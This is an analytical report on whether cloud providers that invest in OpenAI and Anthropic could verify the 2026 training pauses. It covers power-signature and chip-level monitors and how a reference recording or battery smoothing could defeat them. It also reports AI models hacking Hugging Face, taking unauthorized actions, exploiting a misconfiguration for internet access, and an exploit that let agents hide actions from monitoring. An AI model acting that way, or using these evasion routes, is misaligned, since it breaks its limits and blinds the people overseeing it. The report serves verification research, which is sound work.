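# Can cloud providers that invest in AI developers confirm that training has stopped?

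## What a cloud provider would be asked to confirm

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, train their AI models largely on computers that other companies own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run many of these data centers. These three also hold shares in the developers, earn large sums by renting machines to them, and sell their own AI products. In 2026, both developers announced more than once that they had halted or postponed some of their training for safety reasons. Outsiders have little means of checking such announcements, and the company that owns the machines is an obvious one to ask. It is harder to say whether its answer could be trusted, given its financial interests.

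Here, a developer is a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. A provider owns or runs the data centers the developer uses. The relying party has to decide whether to believe that training has stopped. It may be a rival developer that has also promised to stop, a government, or the public.

Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), credits RL with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants.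 Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. It doesn't change the weights, and it continues during a pause because customers keep using the products. Training and inference can use the same accelerators, the specialized chips on which models run, so a busy data center doesn't show whether training has stopped. RL makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model has to run to produce the attempts.

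A pause here means a declared period, with a start date and an end date, in which a developer does no pretraining or RL on its frontier models. Without those dates, a cloud provider would have nothing definite to check. A pause of this kind is stricter than anything either company did in 2026.

Three kinds of statement could back up a pause. An announcement comes from the developer and covers everything it does. An attestation is a signed statement by a provider that a named developer did no training on the provider's machines in a stated period, so it covers only those machines. In an independent check, someone with no financial interest in the developer or the provider tests the attestation. Anthropic already applies part of that standard to the outside evaluators of its own models, who should hold no equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

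### The pauses of 2026

In July, several of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's researchers later judged that Astra, then unreleased, met the company's own threshold for a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI went first, announcing in a blog post on August 18 that it had paused some of its RL workloads for two weeks and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold (Deutscher 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). The summary at the top of a TIME article on the same news said that OpenAI was pausing "frontier training efforts" (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), which is much broader than pausing some RL workloads for two weeks. Anyone who had read only that summary might have expected idle machines and mistaken ordinary work on them for a breach.

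Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a temporary halt involving RL. Anthropic's later filing for its public share sale is more specific. According to a summary of the filing in UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*, the company suspended certain cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and its "higher-risk" RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task. Other RL could therefore carry on, and a provider that saw RL running on its machines would have had no obvious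 way to know whether the suspended environments were part of it.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months. It lasted 11 days. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, says that RL training "and internal inference of our frontier models" resumed on October 1. The pause had therefore covered some inference as well as training. To confirm that part, a provider would have had to distinguish OpenAI's own use of its models from its customers' use. The statement giving the restart date came on October 23, so a party relying on it would have learned of the restart three weeks late.

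In all of these cases, the developer was the source for what had stopped and for how long. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly confirmed any of these accounts. Two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their findings are relevant to whether OpenAI could contain its agents but are not evidence of whether the chips had stopped training.

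### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

The next announcement concerned a training run that had not begun. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for AI legislation and steps Anthropic was taking on its own. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons given were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI.

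The LessWrong title calls this a pause, but it doesn't meet the definition above. The passage covers only the pretraining of one model, not RL on existing models. It also describes a change of plan, which leaves no trace on a provider's machines. A provider might be able to confirm that no large pretraining run began before January, but finding out whether one would otherwise have begun in November would require Anthropic's internal documents.

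Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's own papers are the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to proceed. The post concedes that the date probably moved, because Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and the filing is better evidence of a delay than an announcement alone would be, though it gives investors a duration and no dates to check. The post goes too far in claiming that nobody outside Anthropic will see the day pretraining starts. Whoever hosts the run may well see it, and that possibility is the whole reason to ask a provider.

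Other commitments from the same weeks would be even harder for a provider to confirm. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so whether the rule applies depends on the purpose of the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on RL. A provider's usage records would not contain a customer's loss figures unless the customer supplied them.

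Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation that would block the training of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A government enforcing such a law would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it too would need to know whether a forbidden run had taken place.

The closest thing to an outside check at either company is METR's work at Anthropic. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to model architecture or customer data, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The first report from this kind of access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's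 research. It was not meant to confirm a pause, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic considers computing and training information commercially sensitive. METR could perhaps examine the records that would settle whether a training run had stopped and publish its conclusion without the public ever seeing those records.

### Providers as intermediaries

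The idea of asking the provider predates these pauses. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, start from the complaint that oversight of frontier AI often rests on reports by the developers themselves, who have growing reasons to obscure the results. They propose that the companies supplying the computing act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, in four capacities:

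- As securers, providers protect models and data from theft, with guarded buildings, up-to-date firmware and firewalls.
- As record keepers, they retain high-level information on who used how much computing. They already gather much of it for billing.
- As verifiers, they actively check that a customer is who it claims to be and that its workloads match what it has reported.
- As enforcers, they cut off or limit a customer that breaks the rules.

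To confirm a pause, a cloud provider would act as a verifier and draw on the records it holds as a record keeper. The paper gives a similar example. Suppose a rule requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A developer tells its provider what it is using the machines for, such as training several small models and no large one. The provider compares this with actual usage and flags any mismatch for investigation. Confirming a pause would work the same way, except that the developer would declare no frontier training at all.

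Heim and colleagues give several reasons why providers are suited to this. Unlike algorithms, computing hardware is physical, so outsiders can detect and count it, and its owner can deny people access. Few companies have enough of it, and each tends to serve several AI firms, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with. Providers can also identify the relevant customers by the scale of their usage and leave everyone else alone. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep customer records and act on suspicious transactions.

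Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible and think it likely that providers could recognize large-scale pretraining and inference. They say providers currently cannot check the particular code or data in a workload without looking at the customer's code or data directly. Their summary of what providers can classify does not mention RL, which was what the developers were mostly pausing by 2026. They also list evasion as an open problem, since a customer who knows how a provider classifies workloads could try to disguise one.

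The paper acknowledges that treating developer, provider and regulator as separate parties does not quite fit the industry. It cites the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google, as a complication for oversight, and proposes that its rules cover providers that are part of an AI firm or closely linked to one. But it describes itself as a conceptual model meant to start a debate, not a finished policy.

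The paper based its main case study, the United States, on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for reports on large training runs and identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no government appears to have adopted the four-part scheme since. In 2026, the effort has gone into placing evaluators inside the developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. None of the five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation is framed as a duty on cloud providers.

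### The argument for relying on an attestation

The case for believing a provider can nonetheless stand without any particular law behind it. It needs four premises:

1. The provider can tell training from other work on its machines.
2. Its records cover the developer's relevant computing, that is, every place where the developer could train a frontier model.
3. It would report a breach if it saw one.
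4. Outsiders could find out if it did not.

If all of these hold, a relying party has good reason to take a clean attestation as evidence that the pause is real. Each can fail independently. A provider that cannot distinguish RL from inference, even with data on power draw and network traffic, might unknowingly sign a false attestation. A developer could stop training on one company's machines and continue on another's, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format and pool the results. A provider that owns part of the developer may see a breach clearly but stand to lose money by reporting it.

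A clean attestation provides little assurance if the provider is unlikely to report a breach, as some invented numbers illustrate. Let c be the chance that secret training would run on this provider's machines, d the chance that the provider would recognize it there, and r the chance that the provider would then report it. If the developer cheats, the provider still issues a clean attestation with probability 1 − c × d × r. Suppose a relying party starts with a 10% suspicion of cheating, and the provider always signs when the pause is genuine. If c is 0.8 and both d and r are 0.9, about 35% of breaches go unreported, and a clean attestation lowers the suspicion from 10% to roughly 4%. If r is only 0.3, 78% of breaches go unreported, and the suspicion falls only to 8%.

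The fourth premise matters mostly because it affects r. A provider that expects to be found out has a reason to report even when reporting costs it money. Much of what Heim and colleagues propose is modeled on banking, where supervisors can inspect banks' records and fine them for staying silent. If a cloud provider signed an attestation about a pause today, no such supervisor would check it, so the relying party would have to judge the provider's incentives itself.

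## What shows that a cluster has stopped training, and who can see it

To attest credibly that training has stopped, a provider must first be able to tell training from other work on its machines. Providers already hold some of the evidence about what a cluster (a group of linked computers that can share one job) is doing, developers hold the most informative part, and outsiders have almost none. Most of the provider's evidence shows how hard the machines are working and how much data they exchange, but not which model is involved or what the work is for.

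### Billing and reservation records

To bill a customer, a provider needs records of which machines the customer reserved and for how long. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024, found that customers could hardly alter these records.

At that time a frontier pretraining run needed tens of thousands of accelerators, joined by a fast network and reserved for weeks or months. Inference for a popular product can occupy just as many chips, but each copy of the model needs only a small group of them, and the groups can be in different places. A reservation is therefore much better evidence of what a customer could have done with the machines than of what the customer did.

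The records do set an upper limit on the computing a customer could have used, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time, and the share of peak speed that real work achieves. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators through a two-week pause. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, puts the speed of each H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed the 10,000 chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, or 4 × 10²⁴ at the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume in a similar estimate. Shavit puts the training of PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, at 2.6 × 10²⁴. A run of that size would fit inside the pause, and the bill would look the same if the chips had spent the whole time answering customers' questions. Billing records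 alone can rule out a run only when the developer's reservation is too small for it, which will seldom be true of a company that keeps its machines while it pauses.

### Activity on the chips and between them

Chip utilization is the share of an accelerator's capacity in use at a given moment. Counters inside the chip track how many instructions it executes and how quickly it reads and writes its memory. A large pretraining run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate throughout. Inference varies more, because the number of requests rises and falls and its two stages load the chip differently. The chip's calculating speed limits prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, and its memory speed limits decode, when the model generates its answer piece by piece. A single utilization figure would not distinguish a busy inference service from a training run, but readings of calculation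 and memory together might.

Developers can read these counters because their software runs on the machines. Some providers were collecting them by 2024, and Heim and colleagues thought others could start doing so with their existing tools.

Traffic between chips is probably more revealing than utilization. A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights across many. After each training step, the chips must pool their results before starting the next. This produces heavy, regular traffic across the whole cluster, in patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the work. Training involves very little traffic with the internet. Inference needs much less communication between chips, but the cluster constantly receives requests from the outside world and sends back answers.

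Providers monitor traffic between machines to keep the network working. They meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. They also know the network's layout, so they know which machines could have worked on the same job. An outsider would need either the provider's cooperation or a physical tap on the cables to see this traffic.

Researchers have had some success in classifying work from readings like these. In one project that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Telling model types apart is not quite the same as telling whether training has stopped, however. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine and with more uniform software than a commercial data center would have. Heim and colleagues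 add that a 5% error rate could be too high when each mistake might lead to a false accusation to a regulator. They would have staff follow up whenever an automatic check of a customer's declaration gave an unclear result.

### Electric power

In each step of a large training run, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes about 30% less. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because thousands of chips go through it together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Data-center and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem. Inference should have no steady rhythm, because the software keeps adding and removing requests.

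Providers already measure power use to maintain their clusters. With the owner's permission, an outsider could in principle measure it too, by clamping a meter around the cable that feeds the building. The meter would have to take frequent readings, because a utility that recorded consumption only every 15 minutes would average out the rhythm in power use.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a simulated data center to estimate how well such a meter might work. One large job takes 90% of the power used for AI, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (short runs that adjust a finished model) share the rest. The large job is training in half of the simulated cases and inference in the other half. The software has to distinguish between the two using five minutes of readings from a single meter.

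A simple test would look for a peak at one frequency in the power readings. That fails when the rhythm drifts, as it does in real runs whenever a slow chip, an overheated machine or a congested network link holds up the rest. The method that Kimpson and colleagues use, which came from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, follows the rhythm as it moves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and gives the whole reading a score:

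V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the frequency band chosen in frame j, from a range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. L is the logarithm of the power in that band relative to the median for the frame. The penalty λ, set to 1, lowers the score for large jumps in frequency between consecutive frames. The software keeps the best score from all possible paths through the frames. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores high, while inference scores low because its strongest frequency keeps jumping. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

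The threshold gives a false alarm on 1% of readings taken without a large training run. When the operator did nothing to hide the run, the software detected every training run with up to 0.4 cycles per second of drift and 96% of runs with the most drift tested. The best detector theoretically possible would have caught at most four percentage points more. The simple peak test caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of those with 0.4 cycles per second of drift.

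These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over half a second or less. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The two-reading minimum assumes the meter lacks the filter many digital instruments use to remove fast fluctuations. With a sharp filter of that kind, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each of the 288 five-minute readings in a day, so a data center running only inference and small background jobs would set off about three alarms a day, or 40 in a two-week pause. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's readings into one result. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

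It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real building. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements. Its developers found that it broadly agreed with public power records, but they couldn't test it precisely because companies don't share measurements at that scale. The inference half, which mostly determines the false-alarm rate, is weaker. Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from descriptions of how inference software schedules requests and did not compare it with real readings.

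The software detects a rhythm in power use, but that rhythm can also come from work other than training. Servers that only read prompts can produce a similar cycle, as can bulk evaluations, in which a developer runs a model through thousands of test questions. A developer that has paused for safety reasons would probably run many such evaluations, since the pause is meant to make time for them, and they are the work most likely to cause a false alarm. The software could also miss a training run if a data center installs batteries to smooth out its power swings for the sake of the grid and the meter is on the grid side of the batteries.

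A meter on the building also can't show whose training run produced the rhythm or how large the run was. This matters if several companies share the site or if the developer is allowed to keep some small training jobs going. An attestation names one developer, so the provider would have to combine the reading with its own records of which machines that developer was using.

### A test on a real chip

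Measurements nearer the chip give finer detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of individual GPUs. In one, a probe on the power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. In the other, once-a-second readings from the GPU's own sensors did so with 98.2% accuracy. A provider with access to those sensors could collect those readings without installing anything.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) presented a detector that learns only from permitted work, in this case prefill, decode and idling, and flags anything else. Most earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity over several days, using a language model with 168 million parameters. The detector examined the current in five-second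 windows and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On the test day, Kimpson scattered short episodes of training among ordinary inference, the shortest about five seconds long. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran inference for only 28 minutes, which is too little to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as six an hour.

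These are real measurements, but of one chip running one small model. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a developer serving many models would have far more kinds of permitted work to record. Kimpson did not test the method at that scale or with that variety of work.

Kimpson's most useful finding for a provider's attestation is that mistakes in the reference, the recordings of permitted work from which the monitor learns, caused two sorts of failure. When the reference left out idling altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless, but obviously so. When Kimpson trained the monitor only on decode but also used idle time to set its alarm threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. An honest technician could make this second mistake, and because the monitor also raised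 no false alarms, it appeared from the outside to be working perfectly.

The chip's operator could also spoil the monitor on purpose by running training while the reference is being recorded. The monitor can then learn to accept training and fail to flag it later. A provider with a stake in the developer would be able to do this, because it would be recording the reference on its own machines. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several days. In a rough check, a reference taken on a single day led the monitor to wrongly flag 29% of the decode work from other days. He also recommends running known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. In his tests, the monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one such run would have revealed the problem.

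An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the chip did something outside the permitted list. In the tests, the monitor flagged nearly all of the non-AI work. It also flagged a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, which is not training by the usual definition because the weights never changed.

An operator who wants to hide a training run can weaken most of these methods, though this often takes considerable extra computing. Nobody has tested the methods against every way of hiding a run.

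### Job and storage logs

The best evidence is in the developer's own files. A scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, keeps a list of jobs, with start and end times and the number of chips each used. Training jobs also save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights, at intervals so that the run can resume after a failure. Inference loads a finished set of weights and leaves it unchanged. A series of checkpoints dated during a pause would be close to proof that the developer had trained something. A scheduler log with no training jobs in it would be good evidence that it hadn't, if outsiders could be sure that the log was complete.

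Who holds these logs depends on how the developer uses the cloud. If the developer runs its own scheduler, it holds them itself. If it uses the provider's scheduling service, the provider has some of them. A provider that stores the checkpoints might see large files arriving at regular intervals without being able to read them. Providers collected every category of information that Heim and colleagues examined except a job's code, data and settings, which by design they generally can't inspect.

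Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's logs against its chips. At random moments, low-level software on each chip would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask for the transcripts that accounted for them. Tests would then show whether the training described could have produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could train on machines the inspectors didn't know about.

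Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Shavit calculated the smallest number to check in each inspection period as:

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

C is the number of chips the company owns, H is the size of the forbidden run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run therefore needs H/(aT) chips. Tₘ is the length of the inspection period in days, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip records each day, p is the inspectors' target probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and recorded at least one fingerprint of it. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. For a company with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month would take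 771 inspections a year. Catching a run 13 times larger would take only 60.

Shavit presented this as a proposed design with unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the security features it needed. He also saw no easy way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing something else, such as climate modeling. Some chips would therefore have to stay outside the scheme, and the guarantee would cover only those the company let inspectors monitor.

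Shavit's framework has the owner of the chips explain what happened on them. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider might be able to hand over the fingerprints, but only the developer could explain them, so this kind of check would need both companies to cooperate.

### Limits on the provider's view

A cloud provider often runs software beneath its customers' programs that lets it read the chips' counters. Some customers manage the whole machine themselves, which may remove that access. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider can still measure the machine's power use and its traffic with other machines, so it would lose the most detailed evidence but not all of it.

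Encryption hides the contents of what remains. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares the guarantees that the three largest providers give their customers. Microsoft encrypts data in storage and in transit, and customers can keep their own keys so that Microsoft cannot read it. Amazon also lets customers keep their own keys and gives them control over their content. Google encrypts stored customer content by default.

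All three also sell confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the data center's operator can't see into. Amazon says its staff can maintain such machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which can access customers' data. Google promotes its version specifically for AI work. Confidential computing could both hinder and help attestations. Heim and colleagues hope the technology will eventually let a customer prove particular facts about a job, such as which code it ran, without revealing anything else. That would rely on hardware attestation, a cryptographic report from the chip about its software.

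The providers' policies restrict them further. According to Lu, Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no backdoors into its products. Google's looser terms allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Lu found no public sign that any leading provider examines the details of the models its customers train. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually large customers and may have negotiated different terms.

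Under these protections, a provider can still see how many machines a customer reserved and how much electricity they used, but not the evidence that would settle a doubtful case, such as job names or file contents. A developer that wanted others to believe it had paused could waive the confidentiality terms and let the provider look. If it announced a pause but refused to do so, anyone relying on the announcement could treat the refusal as a reason to doubt it.

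### Monitoring on a government's behalf

A government might instead require providers to watch for forbidden training. In the United States, that would raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The amendment binds the government, not private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and the same limits then apply.

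Courts disagree on how to tell when that has happened. The closest precedents that Lu finds involve images of child sexual abuse, which online platforms must report when they discover them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted for the government, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. In a similar case the following year, Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons to search was enough for the same result. By analogy, a law requiring cloud providers to report forbidden training they already knew about would probably be safe, but one requiring them to inspect customers' data for it would be much riskier. Since providers don't examine their customers' models now, they would struggle to argue that they had started for their own reasons.

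Courts would probably protect the privacy of encrypted content but not of usage records. In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that people have no protected privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to see computing purchases and usage logs in the same way. For encrypted content, she relies on *Riley* (2014), about searching a suspect's phone, and *Carpenter* (2018), about obtaining records of a phone's location. In both cases the Court was reluctant to apply older rules to large stores of digital data.

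The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a right to privacy, since it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not traditionally protect. Lu's reply that encrypting a file is more like locking a briefcase seems stronger, because a reader can work out a code or a foreign language from general knowledge, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key. No court has yet decided the question for data in the cloud.

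US free speech law also limits the government's power to force companies to make statements. Lu thinks providers could be required to report plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much computing it used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model was dangerous would be harder to defend, and an order to write software that broke the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Requiring a provider to confirm a pause would be relatively easy to defend, but not as easy as requiring it to report how many chips a developer used. Stating that none of those chips did any training involves interpreting evidence, and the provider might get it wrong.

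Most of these difficulties arise when monitoring is compulsory. A developer that has asked for an attestation and agreed in writing to what the provider may inspect is not being searched against its will. The consent would have to be specific, though. Lu notes that courts have split over whether accepting standard terms of service counts as consent to a search.

### How reinforcement learning blurs the signals

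The developers' pauses in 2026 mostly involved RL, which neither power study included. Heim and colleagues placed RL in a stage they called enhancement, in which a developer refines a trained model on a smaller set of data, and they expected to tell the stages apart partly by size. Size has become a less reliable guide, since by August 2026 OpenAI had planned an RL run large enough that putting it on hold made the news.

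A model's attempts at tasks during RL are inference, and they can take up much of the computing. If a developer runs the attempts on one group of machines and adjusts the weights on another, most of the chips will look as though they are answering customers, while a smaller group will look like a modest training run. If the same machines do both jobs, they will alternate between the two patterns, perhaps over minutes rather than seconds.

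The records a provider holds therefore become harder to interpret:

- Billing records would show the same reservation either way.
- Utilization and memory readings would resemble decode for as long as the model was making attempts.
- Internet traffic would be low, since no customers are involved. It would also be low if the developer were testing a finished model.
- Traffic inside the cluster might help, because the machines making attempts need fresh weights after each adjustment, whereas a model serving customers can run for weeks on the same ones.

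Power readings might still reveal the training steps. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the software found every training run, even when the run accounted for only a fifth of the AI load. A meter might detect the training steps in an RL run if they drew a similar share of the power and repeated about once a second. Whether real RL runs behave that way is not publicly known, and it probably varies between developers.

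Safety tests are the hardest activity to distinguish from training. To check whether a model misbehaves, a developer may run it in the same simulated environment it would use for RL and score its attempts with the same software. The only difference is whether the weights change afterward. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk RL environments in 2026. If it had kept testing models in those environments without training them, its cloud provider would have seen much the same activity on much the same machines.

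A provider with good network and utilization records could probably say that no large pretraining run took place on its machines, and could say so with more confidence if the developer had declared what each group of machines was for. Those records alone would not let it rule out RL. A fingerprint of the weights would come much closer to showing whether RL had stopped. Shavit suggested in a footnote that inspectors could use fingerprints to check inference in the same way as training. A model's fingerprint would stay the same throughout the pause if the model were only answering questions or taking tests, but would change during RL. For now, the developer holds the files needed to make that comparison.

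## Why one provider's records cover only part of a developer's computing

Even if Amazon could reliably tell training from other work, it could truthfully attest that Anthropic did no training on Amazon's machines while Anthropic trained on Google's. A relying party wants assurance that the developer did no training anywhere, and no single provider knows enough to give it.

Suppose the developer in the invented case above, still under 10% suspicion, uses four of the more diligent providers equally and would cheat on one of them at random. A clean attestation from one provider lowers the suspicion only to about 8%, while clean attestations from all four lower it to about 2%. If the developer knew which provider was going to sign, it could train somewhere else, and the single attestation would be no evidence that training had stopped.

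### Where Anthropic computes

Anthropic owns little of the hardware it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it was also committed to leases worth roughly $321.4 billion that would begin later (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's commitments, partly because the company kept amending its share-sale filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion in the first public version, dated October 26. The November 2 amendment gave $895.4 billion. The November 10 amendment gave $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic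 Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The totals also measure different things. Forlini's figure includes $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) notes that the November 2 total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. A week later, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) still gave the total as $900.9 billion and listed the largest parts by supplier. The table combines those amounts with dates from Infobae and Forlini and details of the two smaller suppliers from technology analyst Nick Patience.

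| Supplier | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Leases of equipment built around TPUs, the accelerators Google designs |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud hosting, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs, through 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Cloud services, to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Cloud services, from November 2026 |
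| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Capacity to 2033, if Nscale finds the financing |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Capacity to 2034, though Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract after Lambda missed a deadline |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three providers that hold shares in Anthropic, account for at least $278.5 billion, or 31% of the total committed, so attestations from all three would leave most of the money uncovered. That percentage is only a rough guide to where Anthropic's work runs today, because the contracts cover different periods and much of the capacity does not exist yet. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

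A scheme designed in April 2026 around the three big cloud providers would have missed SpaceX, which by July was one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google's minimum, spread evenly over its contract, is about $1.4 billion a month. The SpaceX machines are in two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a SpaceX filing quoted on Willison's blog (2026). By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

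Smaller contracts are harder to trace. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, tracks Anthropic's deals through its suppliers' filings. A deal with CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, was reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but it appears only in a CoreWeave press release and not in the company's filings with the US securities regulator. The $900.9 billion total also excludes arrangements without a fixed dollar amount. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term deals. Such purchases could add a supplier before it appears in any list drawn from annual or quarterly filings.

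### Chips that Anthropic leases itself

Some of Anthropic's computing will not come from a cloud provider in the usual sense. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

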